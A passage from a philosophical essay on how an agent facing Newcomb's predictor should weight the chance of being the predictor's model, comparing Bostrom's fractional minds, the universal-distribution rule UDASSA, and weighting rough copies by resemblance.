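In one case, each gate has a reliable core that a chance device sometimes disables, but on this run the device disables none of them. Klein's account implies that the computer carried out the program, because every gate had the right disposition and used it. The chance that a gate might have failed makes no difference, so there is one full experience.

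In another case, the chance device disables some of the cores, but random outputs happen to match what their gates would have produced. Bostrom judges that the computer imitated the program without carrying it out, because the gates' dispositions were missing and played no part in producing the outputs. Taken strictly, this would mean that the whole experience is lost if a single gate fails for an instant, even if its random output is correct. It would be more natural to say that the experience survives wherever large enough parts of the circuit worked properly, as in the case of insulated stretches, but Bostrom doesn't discuss this.

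The remaining explanation is that the gates are probabilistic by nature. An AND gate should output 1 only when both inputs are 1. Bostrom's probabilistic version gives the correct output with probability 0.99 for every combination of inputs, and it has no reliable core that could be on or off. Its disposition is a tendency to be right, and it has that disposition on every run. Unlike with the other gates, there is no yes-or-no answer to whether the disposition worked on a particular run.

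Bostrom then imagines a series of computers with less and less reliable gates, each of which happens to complete a perfect run. The first computer has deterministic gates and carries out the program, while the last has gates whose outputs are unrelated to their inputs and doesn't carry it out. A sharp cut-off at some point in the series would be implausible. The experience can't disappear piece by piece either, because all the gates in a computer are equally unreliable and there is no reason for one part of the experience to survive rather than another. He concludes that the whole experience fades in quantity while its character stays the same, so that a computer might produce, for example, 0.85 of a mind.

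Bostrom uses this idea against an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons of a man called Joe with silicon chips, one at a time, without changing how they respond to their inputs. If Joe's experience faded, his bright reds might turn to pale pinks, yet he would go on reporting bright red. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that an attentive, rational person could be so wrong, and concludes that the experience doesn't fade. Bostrom replies that the quantity of experience could fall while the red stayed just as bright, so Joe would have nothing to notice. This reply undermines the argument, but it gives no reason to think that silicon reduces the quantity of experience.

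According to Bostrom, if a pain fell from 1 unit to 0.3 but felt exactly the same, there would be less pain in the same sense that there is less when one person has it instead of two. This comparison makes the fraction intelligible to someone who already accepts that identical experiences add up, but someone who counts them only once has no similar comparison to rely on.

### A fraction or no definite number

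The argument from gradual change rules out a sharp cut-off, but it doesn't show that the cases in between have exact fractions. It could be indeterminate whether a computer with moderately unreliable gates carries out the program, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Bostrom recognises this alternative and replies that fractions could then refine our concept of a mind, allowing us to state definite truths where the old concept was too imprecise.

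Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole*, define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that occur together, such as the warmth and taste of a mouthful of tea. They distinguish the possibility that the number of subjects is a definite fraction, such as exactly 0.3589, from the possibility that it is neither definitely zero nor definitely one. They argue that the processes behind consciousness vary gradually on almost every naturalistic theory, so it would be surprising if subjects always appeared suddenly and whole. They claim only that at least one of the two possibilities can occur.

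They report that philosophers they talk to resist fractions more than indeterminacy, and they see why, since it isn't obvious what would make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction. They illustrate the difficulty with global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Suppose a workspace of size 1,000 gave no subjects and one of size 2,000 gave exactly one. A workspace of size 1,500 would give 0.5 of a subject if the number grew linearly with size and about 0.58 if it grew logarithmically, and the example gives no reason to prefer either.

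A single number above one can also mislead by hiding how the parts are connected. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine an AI system in orbit that controls 200 robots, each with its own processor. The system might be one subject if the connections are dense and 201 if they are sparse. Calling an intermediate case "101" would make it sound like 101 people. Bostrom's leaky computer is simpler, because its halves have identical experiences and only their degree of separation varies. But if the insulation leaked more in some places than in others, a figure like 1.78 would hide that too.

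They also answer the objection that nobody can imagine being part of a subject, since even the faintest experience is already an experience. They reply that being a borderline subject doesn't feel any single, definite way, so anyone who tries to imagine it vividly has imagined something else. In Bostrom's picture, by contrast, 0.85 of an experience feels just like a whole one, so an agent can't tell from the inside whether it is the original or a fractional model. If the model is instead a borderline subject, an agent who is certain of having a definite experience might conclude that it must be the original. That inference looks unsafe, because the model's computation would lead it to express the same certainty.

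Indeterminacy leaves some choices open but not others. If it is indeterminate whether the predictor's model is a subject at all, w could be 0 or 1. At the usual stakes, one-boxing loses $1,000 if w is 0 and gains $499,500 if w is 1, so the agent has no definite answer. If leaky insulation makes it indeterminate whether there are one or two models, and the predictor reads the result of only one half, one-boxing gains $499,500 with one model and $333,000 with two, so it is better either way.

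An agent might treat an indeterminate model as one that has a 50% chance of existing. A thirder would then have a credence of 1/3 in being the model, the same as for a definite model of weight 0.5. But uncertainty normally concerns a fact that someone could discover. If the matter is indeterminate, there is no such fact, and the agent has no evident reason to choose 50% over 20% or 80%.

### From quantity of experience to credence

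Bostrom's fractions measure how much experience a system produces, while the agent needs to know how confident to be that it is the model. He thinks fractional numbers of minds might one day matter for ethics or for questions of evidence, but he doesn't say how credence should depend on them. Setting w to 0.85 because a computer produces 0.85 of a mind therefore requires a further assumption.

The best support for that step comes from his argument about the background radiation, in which the strength of evidence depends on how often each kind of experience occurs. Suppose an agent knows that it is running on one of 185 computers, of which 85 are fully reliable and produce one experience each, while the other 100 produce 0.85 of an experience each. Each group then produces a total of 85 experiences. If credence follows frequency, and fractions of an experience count on the same scale as whole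 ones, the agent should consider itself equally likely to be in either group. Each unreliable computer would then get 0.85 times the credence of a reliable one.

On the other hand, the thought "which one am I?" occurs once in each of the 185 computers and feels the same in all of them. Someone who divides credence equally among candidates that can't tell themselves apart would give the unreliable group 100/185, or about 54%. Tomasik proposed a similar principle for ethics, that two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you can't tell from the inside which one you are. He later decided it was inadequate, partly because it doesn't determine how detailed a system must be to count as a version of you.

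The choice between 50% and 54% depends on whether 0.85 is literally a number of experiences or only a measure of how well the hardware carries out a program. Bostrom's gradual series supports the view that something varies by degree, but that would be true on either reading. Proportional credence therefore requires both that 0.85 is literally a number of experiences and that credence follows quantity.

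### From gate reliability to a decision

An agent who accepts both premises still needs a formula, and Bostrom gives none. He says only that the degree of experience varies smoothly with how deterministic the components are, from one mind when they are fully deterministic to none when they are purely random. Many formulas fit this description. Let r be the probability that a gate gives the correct output, so that r = 0.5 is a coin toss. The weight could be 2r − 1, which falls linearly from 1 to 0 as r falls from 1 to 0.5. It could also be r raised to the number of operations in the run, which is the probability that every operation is correct.

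The table compares the two for a very short run of 1,000 operations. It assumes d = 1 and the usual stakes.

| Reliability of each gate (r) | Weight if w = 2r − 1 | Gain from one-boxing | Weight if w = r^1000 | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.9998 | $499,450 | 0.905 | $474,495 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | $494,444 | 0.00004 | −$957 |

With gates that are right 99% of the time, the agent should take one box under the first formula and both under the second. The second formula is hard to believe for a mind, because a mind would need vastly more than 1,000 operations, and even a tiny error rate would then reduce the weight almost to nothing. Bostrom assumes that real computers run their programs even though their components are imperfect. If neurons are also probabilistic components, the second formula would leave almost no experience in the original, and w would depend on the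 ratio of two tiny numbers.

The predictor's record is some evidence of how reliable its gates are. A run of 1,000 operations with these gates goes perfectly only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a predictor that needed perfect runs would predict poorly. If such a predictor has an excellent record, r^1000 must be close to 1, and the two formulas nearly agree. But a well-designed model might reach the right prediction despite many small errors, so its good record would be little evidence about its gates. Runs with errors also raise the separate question of how much a model counts when its thoughts differ from the agent's.

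On the four tests, counting fractions of a mind does better than counting whole minds mainly when the physical difference is small. As insulation thickens, the credence in being a model can rise smoothly from 1/2 to 2/3, with no single layer adding a whole candidate. A smooth formula can still be steep, as the fall from 0.905 to 0.00004 shows. If Bostrom's judgement about such runs applied to a single gate, one lucky malfunction would suddenly remove a mind, which would fail the test outright.

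On redundancy the result is mixed. Thicker wires and duplicated gates leave the credence alone, but a second complete computer still raises it.

A more serious problem is that an agent may not be able to tell what fraction of a mind it is. A fractional mind has exactly the same thoughts as a whole one, so introspection can't reveal the fraction. Testing the gates wouldn't be enough either, because a gate with a reliable core that chance sometimes disables could produce the same statistics as a gate that is probabilistic by nature. Yet after a run with no malfunctions, the first kind of gate gives one mind and the second gives a fraction. If every apparently random failure has a hidden deterministic cause, perhaps no computer contains gates of the second kind. The agent would therefore have to settle a question in fundamental physics before it could calculate w.

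Self-consistency is usually easy to satisfy, because the quality of the predictor's hardware doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do. It can fail under the formula based on the whole run. Suppose the gates are right 99% of the time, and the reasoning that leads to one-boxing takes 1,000 operations while the reasoning that leads to two-boxing takes 100. An agent who expects to one-box gives the model a weight of 0.00004 and calculates that two-boxing is better by $957. One who expects to two-box gives it a weight of 0.37 and calculates that one-boxing is better by about $267,000. Under the formula based on each gate, the weight is 0.98 whichever way the agent reasons, so one-boxing is self-consistent.

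## Giving more weight to bulkier or easier-to-locate hardware

Bostrom holds that a thick wire produces no more experience than a thin one, because only parts that work independently add to the count. A rival rule gives more weight to experiences that shorter computer programs can output. Its supporters have argued that this rule gives bulky hardware more weight, because more programs can locate it. A predictor's model might run on hardware that is much smaller, larger or faster than the original's brain, so the rule could give w almost any value.

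Wei Dai first proposed the rule on an internet mailing list in the late 1990s. The programmer Hal Finney explained it on the same list in 2005, and the computer scientist Paul Christiano seems to have arrived at it independently in 2011. According to Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA*, Dai has since abandoned it for a decision theory that doesn't use self-locating credences.

### How programs give weight to experiences

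A universal Turing machine is an abstract computer that can run any program. Imagine tossing a fair coin to choose each bit of a program and then running the result on such a machine. Any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n. The universal distribution gives each string of bits x the probability that the machine will output it:

m(x) = the sum of 2^−(length of p) over every program p that outputs x.

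Short programs add far more to a string's weight than long ones. A 10-bit program adds 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program adds about a millionth, so the weight is roughly 2^−n, where n is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string.

UDASSA applies this to minds by encoding a snapshot of a brain as a string of bits. Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* calls what the snapshot records an observer-moment, a stretch of experience too short to contain any noticeable change. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, you reason as if your present observer-moment were randomly selected from all of them. Combined with the universal distribution, this assumption makes your chance of having a given experience proportional to the weight of its string. The name UDASSA combines the initials of the two parts.

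Finney strongly suspects that most of the weight of an experience like ours comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe from simple laws and one that finds the observer inside it. Such a program can be much shorter than one that spells out the brain state bit by bit. Two observers in the same universe share the first part, so their weights differ only because of the second. As *UDASSA* explains, if one observer takes k more bits to locate, the other has 2^k times the weight.

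The distribution gives weight to experiences, not to the places where they occur. If the model and the original are having exactly the same experience, they correspond to the same string. To work out which one it is, the agent also has to credit each program's contribution to the candidate that the program locates. If the original has weight 1, a model that takes k more bits to locate then has weight w = 2^−k.

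### Copies and thick computers

Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, holds that even exact copies add weight. Suppose a predictor runs identical models on machines A and B. One program generates the universe and reads the brain state from A, and another of about the same length reads it from B. Both programs output the same string, so if each is 1,000 bits long, the string gets a weight of about 2 × 2^−1000, twice what a single run would give it.

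Christiano extended this reasoning to a computer two atoms thick, which someone could split into two computers, each one atom thick and running the same simulation. Either the thick computer already counts as much as the two thin ones together, or splitting it adds weight. He thought the second answer was worse because he could find no sensible point at which the extra weight would appear. The layers might be able to run independently while still touching. Two separate computers might compare their states at intervals and self-destruct if they ever disagreed, and it would be strange if these checks removed one of the minds.

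On his account, the universal distribution supports the first answer. Two equally long programs can point to the thick computer, one to its upper layer and one to its lower layer. Both programs still work after the computer is divided, so the total weight doesn't change. The thick computer therefore counts twice as much as a computer one atom thick, and by the same reasoning a computer 1,000 atoms thick counts 1,000 times as much.

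Speed also matters in a related proposal by Dai. As Finney (2005) describes it in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, a universe contributes to the weight of an experience in proportion to the share of its resources that the experience uses. Finney predicted from this that if anyone miniaturises the human mind or greatly speeds it up, we should be surprised to find ourselves with such a mind, unless there are enough of them to compensate. A predictor has good reason to use a small, fast model, since the prediction has to be finished before the original chooses.

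### The case for a single rule

The rule is attractive because it needs no separate decision about what counts as a copy. Someone who counts whole minds has to say when one computer becomes two, and Bostrom's fractional counts still need a formula that he doesn't supply. Under this rule, the agent handles a half-divided computer like any other case, by adding up the programs that locate it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who published a long critique of the rule in 2021, grants that avoiding the question of how many observers there are is an advantage in principle.

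It also suggests a way to block Schneider and Olum's step-by-step argument from computers to tapes to bare numbers. Under the universal distribution, the rule for decompressing a tape into brain states is part of the program and adds to its length. To produce a brain from a list of step numbers, the program must also contain the brain's starting state or find it elsewhere, so the tape barely shortens the program.

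The third benefit is that the universal distribution can handle infinite worlds. An agent can't divide its credence equally among infinitely many candidates, because any equal share above zero would make the total infinite. The universal distribution gives unequal shares, because a program has to specify where in the universe the observer is. Most positions in an infinite universe take a very long number to write down, so they get very little weight. The weights shrink fast enough to have a finite total, just as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 1.

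Christiano called it the only framework of its kind that he would feel comfortable using for a real decision. But the unequal shares that solve the problem of infinite worlds also apply in small, finite worlds, where they are much harder to accept.

Carlsmith illustrates this with a person who wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking. Suppose the shortest program finds each waking by its room number in binary, which is 1 for the first room and 10 for the second. Carlsmith's machine uses a three-symbol alphabet, so each extra symbol divides the weight by three. On waking, the person should then be 75% confident of being in room 1. A bet that pays $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2 therefore has an expected value of $5. The person accepts it both times and is certain to lose $40 in total.

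Carlsmith doesn't believe he would walk out and find himself in room 1 three times out of four, and it is hard to see why anyone would. He admits that the real shortest program is very unlikely to use room numbers, so the example is exaggerated. Even if the true differences are smaller, as a defender can hope, every extra symbol still reduces the weight by a large factor, and some inequality is unavoidable in an infinite world.

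Some supporters respond by treating the weights as measures of how much they care about each experience. Elias Schmied's forum post *PSA* (2026) describes a two-decade debate between this view and the view that the weights are an objective feature of reality, and finds significant drawbacks in both. In Newcomb's problem, the caring view removes the reason to discount the model. The original gets the money whichever candidate is choosing, so an agent who cares less about the model's experience can still care fully about how the model's choice affects the opaque box.

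### Does a thick computer really count twice?

Dai objected to the thick-computer result with a thought experiment. Suppose you are a simulation on a computer two atoms thick. The operator will either move you to a computer one atom thick or toss a coin and shut you down if it lands tails. Each option halves your expected weight, so if you value your life in proportion to its weight, you should be indifferent. Almost everyone would prefer the move, which they wouldn't notice. Like Dai's example of 100 copies of humanity, this case is about value, and someone could answer it by denying that we should value experiences in proportion to their weight.

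A variant in the discussion of Christiano's proposal is about credence. A simulated person runs on a computer two atoms thick, which will lose one layer if a coin lands heads and keep both if it lands tails. If programs find minds by plain coordinates, the person should expect tails at odds of 2 to 1, because twice as many coordinates will lead to that person after tails. The commenter who proposed the case thinks this shows that programs needn't work that way. A program could locate the computer once, early on, and follow it through time. Losing a layer would hardly affect such a program, so the odds would stay even.

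If the computer instead divides in two, the program that follows it needs an extra bit to specify which half to follow, so each half gets half the weight. This matches the rule, considered for the horse race, of dividing a group's credence when the group splits, and it depends on history in the same way. Thick hardware therefore counts double under one way of finding observers, but thickness makes no difference under another. The definition of the universal distribution gives no basis for choosing between them other than the length of the programs.

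Carlsmith mainly objects that nobody knows which programs are shortest. Christiano's result follows if the program selects from points in space or arrangements of atoms. If it selects from computers, or from patterns of cause and effect, a thick computer may be no easier to find than a thin one. Selecting points at random also seems a poor way to find a mind, since it would nearly always return a bit of gas or rock. A program that selects only from observers avoids this, but it has to contain a definition of an observer, which could be long.

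He also questions whether the shortest programs divide cleanly into a description of the universe and a locator. A program that used some of the same bits for both might be shorter. In that case, the agent couldn't compare two candidates only by how hard each is to locate, and the formula w = 2^−k would fail.

The same uncertainty affects ordinary copies. *UDASSA* applies the rule to Sleeping Beauty and gets two answers. If the programs for all three possible wakings are equally long, the result agrees with thirding. If a program instead uses one bit for the coin toss and, after tails, a second bit for the day, each tails waking gets half the weight of the heads waking, as in halving. The page doesn't settle which answer is correct. If the second is, the extra waking adds no weight to tails, contrary to the principle that copies count.

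Carlsmith illustrates how hard the universal distribution can be to apply with a case in which God tosses a coin and creates ten identical people if it lands heads or ninety if it lands tails. Their rooms have prime numbers, hats of increasing size and pigeons that sing songs of decreasing popularity. A thirder gives heads a probability of 1/10 and a halver gives it 1/2, and neither needs the details of the rooms. Someone using the universal distribution can't answer without knowing whether the shortest program finds people by number, hat, pigeon or something else. Carlsmith says he would be guessing wildly at what the rule implies rather than applying a simplified version of it.

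People with more sympathy for the rule share some of these doubts. In the comments on a LessWrong forum post about the law that gives the probabilities of quantum measurements, one participant gave "decent odds" that neither a thicker computer nor any number of exact copies has any effect. Another, who thought the rule was roughly right, would also be shocked if doubling the thickness of the wires made someone twice as easy to specify, but found it counterintuitive that extra copies should have no effect at all. They added that the rule doesn't settle the question, because for any computable compromise between giving copies full weight and giving them none, some universal machine will produce it.

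### The choice of machine

Every universal machine has its own universal distribution, but the differences between these distributions are limited. One machine can simulate another if its program begins with a fixed set of instructions, whose length doesn't depend on the rest of the program. If the instructions for simulating the second machine on the first take c bits, every string's weight on the first machine is at least 2^−c times its weight on the second.

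Finney worried that this is not enough. Two machines may rank the weights of the same two objects in opposite orders, so one could imply that a coin is more likely to land heads and the other that it is more likely to land tails, and they can't both be right. He hoped that one machine would eventually stand out as the obvious standard, though he conceded that this might sound unlikely. Restricting the choice to simple machines doesn't clearly help, because the theory measures simplicity by program length, which itself depends on the choice of machine.

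In science, evidence can make up for a bad choice of machine. Two people who start with different machines will make increasingly similar predictions as they observe more, because the evidence eventually outweighs any fixed number of bits. But evidence can't help an agent facing a predictor work out whether it is the original or the model, because both have the same experiences up to the choice and no observation can favour either one. Any advantage the machine gave one of them at the start will remain when the agent chooses.

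The universal distribution is also uncomputable. Finding an experience's exact weight would mean finding every program that outputs it, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running after a million years will ever do so. Finney notes that enough computation can approximate the weight, but he knew of no bound on how accurate the result would be. An overlooked program one bit shorter than the best found so far could roughly double a candidate's weight.

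Assuming that everything is computable has another drawback. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, warned that an AI built with the rule could never accept that uncomputable phenomena exist, whatever evidence it observed. He thought the flawed rule could still be a step towards a more general account of rationality.

### A model nine or ten bits harder to find

At the usual stakes, one-boxing is better only if w is above 0.001. That threshold falls between 9 and 10 bits, because 1/1,000 is between 1/2^9 (1/512) and 1/2^10 (1/1,024). The table's values are for d = 1.

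| Extra bits needed to locate the model | Weight of the model (w) | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $499,500 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | $29,333 |
| 9 | 0.00195 | $951 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | −$23 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | −$999 |

With 9 extra bits the agent should take one box, and with 10 it should take both. Hardware could easily account for a difference of this size. Suppose weight is proportional to the resources used, and the model uses 1/32 as much matter as the original's brain and thinks 32 times as fast. Its weight is then 1/32 × 1/32, or 1/1,024, of the original's, so the agent takes both boxes. If the model thinks only 16 times as fast, its weight is 1/512 and the agent takes one. On a computer the size of a warehouse, the model might count for more than the original.

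Encryption could have the same effect. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling it, so a predictor could run the model in a form that looks like noise to anyone without the key. *UDASSA* suggests that a program would then have to locate both the computer and the key, which reduces the weight of the experience. If finding the key takes 10 more bits and the model was otherwise as easy to find as the original, the agent switches from taking one box to taking two, although the model has the same thoughts and the predictor makes the same prediction.

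Changing the universal machine can also easily change the count by 10 bits, little more than the 8 bits a computer typically uses to store one letter. Lengthening both candidates' programs by the same amount would not change w, but one machine might have a short built-in command for finding neurons while another has one for finding transistors. If each command saves 5 bits, switching from the first machine to the second raises the model's weight relative to the original's by a factor of 1,024.

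### How steady is the credence?

Any version of the rule that counts copies fails the test of redundancy, because a second machine doubles the model's weight even if the predictor ignores its output. Christiano's version is more sensitive to redundant hardware than Bostrom's, because thickening the wires also increases the weight.

This weighting handles small changes better. Adding one layer of atoms to a computer already 1,000 atoms thick raises its weight by only 0.1%, and dividing the computer changes nothing. But program lengths come in whole bits, so the weight can jump. If the shortest program locates the model by its slot in a rack, moving the predictor's computer from slot 7 to slot 8 lengthens the binary number from 111 to 1000, which adds a bit and halves w. That move would change the choice of an agent near the threshold.

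The worst failure is in handling ignorance. The agent doesn't normally know how large or fast the predictor's hardware is, and even with a complete description of it, the agent would still need the shortest programs and the right universal machine. Carlsmith considers a fallback: since people can't tell which candidates are easiest to locate, they could treat all those in the same world roughly equally. This returns w to about 1 and recommends taking one box, but the result then comes from ordinary ignorance, with very little contribution from the universal distribution.

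The stakes also favour one-boxing when the agent is unsure of the model's weight. Even if the agent thinks the weight is almost certainly negligible, a chance above about 0.2% that it is 1 justifies taking one box. This reasoning works well for uncertainty about the predictor's hardware. It is less clear that it works for the choice of universal machine, because there may be no fact to be uncertain about, as with an indeterminate model.

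Self-consistency causes little trouble as long as the hardware doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do. It could fail if the predictor made a quick first guess, then ran its model of the agent on a tiny chip for likely one-boxers and a bulky machine for likely two-boxers. Expecting to take one box would then lower the model's weight, which would make two-boxing look better. Expecting to take both would have the opposite effect.

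## Counting a rough copy by how closely it resembles you

So far the model has had the same thoughts as the original, whatever hardware it ran on, but a real predictor might only be able to produce an approximate model. Neal suspects that the best possible simulation of a person would be a conscious being "quite similar" to the original, and that for some people it would have a significant chance of choosing differently. The simulation might remember something at a different moment, or feel something slightly more strongly.

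One way to count such a rough copy is to set its weight w equal to its fidelity s. Fidelity measures how closely the model resembles the original, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for an exact copy. If the model's fidelity is 0.6, the agent's credence in being the model is 0.6/1.6, or 3/8. Fidelity here concerns what the model computes, so unreliable hardware that runs the exact program is a separate case.

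### The case for a sliding scale

Suppose a predictor starts with an exact copy of the agent and removes one small detail at a time. Eventually only a short list of traits is left, like the library loans in Neal's example of prediction by category. The exact copy should count fully and the list shouldn't count at all, but no single removal seems important enough to turn a copy into a non-copy. If physical resemblance falls smoothly, it is natural for the weight to do the same.

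Nobody seems to have defended this exact rule in a published paper. It comes up mostly in forum discussions of Newcomb's problem, where some people have argued that decision theory can't treat copies and simulations differently because there is no sharp line between them. Others have asked why an agent's concern for its copies should drop suddenly when the copies become slightly imperfect. These commenters suggest a sliding scale but don't say how to measure it, and some of them are discussing how much to care about a copy, which is separate from credence.

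The closest written proposal is in *anthropics without reference classes*, a Reducing Suffering essay on what people can infer from their own existence. It recommends a "weighted probability distribution" over the agents you might be, for cases where you are fairly sure you aren't a particular agent but could be mistaken. Suppose one kind of universe contains 10 agents who certainly have your observations, and another, equally common kind contains 100 agents who each have a 50% chance of having them because of noise. The expected numbers of agents with your observations are 10 and 50, so the essay concludes that you are five times as likely to be in the second kind.

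The 50% in this example is the chance that an agent has your observations, not a measure of how much its brain resembles yours. An agent that physically resembles you only slightly could still be certain to have your observations. According to the essay, the weights could in theory always be all or nothing if observations were recorded in enough detail. A 2015 note also describes most of the essay's earlier reasoning as partly confused. So even this source gives little support to weighting by physical resemblance.

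### The all-or-nothing view

The main alternative counts a candidate fully if its experience can't be told apart from the agent's, and otherwise not at all. Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) gives the best-known argument for counting indistinguishable candidates fully. Dr. Evil is on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has built a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, where the duplicate is reading the same message. The Force will torture the duplicate if he doesn't surrender within ten minutes. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil, and should therefore surrender.

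His general principle is that predicaments in the same possible world deserve equal credence if they are subjectively indistinguishable. The second half of the view needs little argument, because an agent that can tell it isn't a certain candidate has no reason to give that candidate any credence.

On this view, most physical differences don't matter. In the *anthropics* essay, George can't see the colour of his own beard, so he can't tell whether he is a black-bearded or a white-bearded version of himself. In another example from the essay, Bob's and Joe's experiences differ only by a small yellow duck at the edge of Bob's vision. Bob's early visual neurons process the duck, but his higher thoughts never register it, so the essay counts the two as indistinguishable. By the same reasoning, a model of the agent could lack thousands of childhood memories and still count fully, as long as the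 agent doesn't try to recall any of them while choosing.

Elga supports equal credence with a thought experiment about a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. They wake only Al after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes already knew that someone would wake in this state however the coin landed. Elga concludes that the person has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a probability of 10%.

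Counting the duplicate for less would change that figure. Suppose that if both men woke, each would give a credence of 2/3 to being Al and 1/3 to being the duplicate, as the fidelity rule requires when s is 0.5. When only one wakes, heads gets a weight of 0.1 × 2/3 and tails gets 0.9 × 1/3, so his credence in heads should be about 18%. The researchers' carelessness in copying Al would then be evidence about how a coin landed. Elga considers and rejects a view of this kind, on which Al's memories of being Al raise his credence in heads slightly above 10%.

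*A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2021) argues that Elga's reasoning is circular, because one of its steps is justified only if we already accept equal credence. The arithmetic above makes this objection plausible, since the probability of heads stays at 10% if Al and the duplicate start with equal credence and changes otherwise. Elga's example therefore clearly shows an unwelcome consequence of a discount, but someone who accepts the discount can also accept the 18%.

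### Weatherson's objections

Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), raises a problem especially relevant to rough copies. Dr. Evil makes 999 duplicates of a student, Dakota, and puts the thousand Dakotas in numbered cells. The cells' colours run gradually from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green, and nobody can tell adjacent cells apart. If Dakota must always give equal credence to being in either of two adjacent cells, she must give the same credence to all thousand. But she can see that her walls are green, so she should give no credence to being in a red cell.

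Weatherson describes two defensible replies. One is to deny, as the philosopher Delia Graff Fara does, that different colours can ever be truly indistinguishable. The other is to count two predicaments as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same predicaments. Neighbouring cells fail this condition because each matches the cell on its far side, which the other doesn't match. Either reply prevents the absurd result but greatly limits the principle. It would no longer guarantee equal credence to a predictor's model whose walls are a shade too blue, even if the agent could never notice the difference.

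Dakota's case might seem to favour a sliding scale that weights each cell by how well it fits her present experience, with high weights for cells close to the green she sees and lower weights for cells further away. These weights couldn't depend on resemblance to the original, because nobody knows which cell the original is in.

Weatherson's main objection is that Elga treats ignorance like a known chance. He compares Al to Jane, who knows that her neighbour Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane thinks there is a 1/6 chance that the die landed on 2, but she knows nothing about the horses. When she hears Mack celebrating, she learns that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Her opinion about the die may now be as vague as her opinion about the horse. Similarly, when Al wakes, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, and he has no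 precise credence that he is Al.

Weatherson would therefore allow a range of credences, such as 0.4 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.8 or even 0 to 1. For exact duplicates, symmetry requires only that the range be the same for each. A rough copy lacks even that symmetry, so a single number like 3/8 is harder to justify. The agent often doesn't need one. If its credence in being the model ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, then with d = 1 and the usual stakes, one-boxing gains at least $199,200 at every point in the range. Only a range that extends almost to 0 leaves the choice open.

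### Can a convincing model predict badly?

Neal comes close to the all-or-nothing view of imperfect simulations. He assumes that the predictor simulates the agent "closely, though not absolutely perfectly", and still gives the agent even odds of being the simulation. In a footnote, he finds it hard to imagine a simulation good enough to leave you unsure whether you are it, but right only 70% of the time. He makes an exception for errors that occur after the simulation has finished, such as when an assistant fills the boxes wrongly.

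If he is right, the fidelity rule would rarely matter, because most models would be either so good that they count fully or so crude that the agent can be sure it isn't one of them. A predictor's poor record would also be evidence that its models aren't candidates for being the agent.

However, Neal's own remarks about memories and feelings suggest an exception. If someone is almost evenly torn between taking one box and two, a tiny difference between them and a model of them could make the model choose differently. Such a person might be unable to tell that they were the model, even though the model was right only 70% of the time. A very crude process could predict someone who always takes both boxes. So a predictor's accuracy with a particular agent depends on how firm the agent's choice is, as well as on how closely the model resembles the agent.

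Aaronson considers only perfect prediction. He sees no operational difference between a perfect predictor of your actions and a second copy of you, since both would respond to every situation exactly as you would. This doesn't settle how to count a model that matches you in most situations, or only when there are boxes to choose from.

### Partial weight and the chance of full weight

A model that counts for a tenth is different from one that has a 10% chance of counting fully, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a predictor runs ten models. If each has a weight of 0.1, their total weight is 1, so the agent's credence in being a model is 1/2. Now suppose the agent instead thinks there is a 10% chance that all ten count fully and a 90% chance that none does. A thirder uses the expected number of models, which is 10 × 0.1 = 1, and again gets a credence of 1/2. A halver keeps the first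 possibility at 10% and divides that equally among eleven candidates, the ten models and the original agent, which gives a credence of 0.1 × 10/11, or about 0.09.

| What the agent believes about the ten models | Credence in being a model (thirding) | Credence in being a model (halving) |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a weight of 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| There is a 10% chance that all ten count fully | 0.50 | 0.09 |
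| Each has a separate 10% chance of counting fully | 0.50 | 0.38 |

In the last row, the agent thinks the models might differ so that some count and others don't. A halver needs to know whether the models all count or all fail to count together, while a thirder needs only the expected number that count. That is why the *anthropics* essay could treat 100 agents that each had a 50% chance of having your observations like 50 agents certain to have them. A halver would have kept even odds between the two kinds of universe in that example, because each was practically certain to contain someone with your observations.

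Whether a weight of 0.1 is a settled discount or a way of expressing doubt can change the choice. Suppose the predictor follows one of the ten models at random, so that each has an influence of 0.1, and the sure sum is $50,000. An agent who gives each model a weight of 0.1 expects to gain $25,000 by one-boxing, but a halver who thinks there is a 10% chance that all ten count fully expects to lose about $36,000. So someone who proposes a weight of 0.1 has to explain which they mean.

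### There is no single measure of resemblance

The formula w = s also needs a way to measure s. It could be the share of neurons that the model reproduces, the share of memories, or the share of choices on which the model and the original agree. A model might reproduce the agent's reasoning about decisions almost perfectly but leave out all its memories of childhood, so s would be low if we measured memories and high if we measured choices. A program could also match all of the agent's choices while working quite differently inside.

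Agreeing on what to measure still wouldn't determine the weight. The weights s, s² and s^10 all fall smoothly from 1 to 0 and rank models in the same order, but for a model with s = 0.5, they are 0.5, 0.25 and about 0.00098. At the usual stakes with d = 1, an agent using either of the first two should take one box, while an agent using the third should take both. The argument from gradual change supports all three formulas equally well.

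The all-or-nothing view also needs a standard for when an agent can tell two experiences apart. But that standard is at least relevant to the agent's question, because an agent uses its experience to work out which candidate it is. It is less obvious why the number of neurons in a model should affect the agent's credence if the missing neurons would make no difference to anything it thinks.

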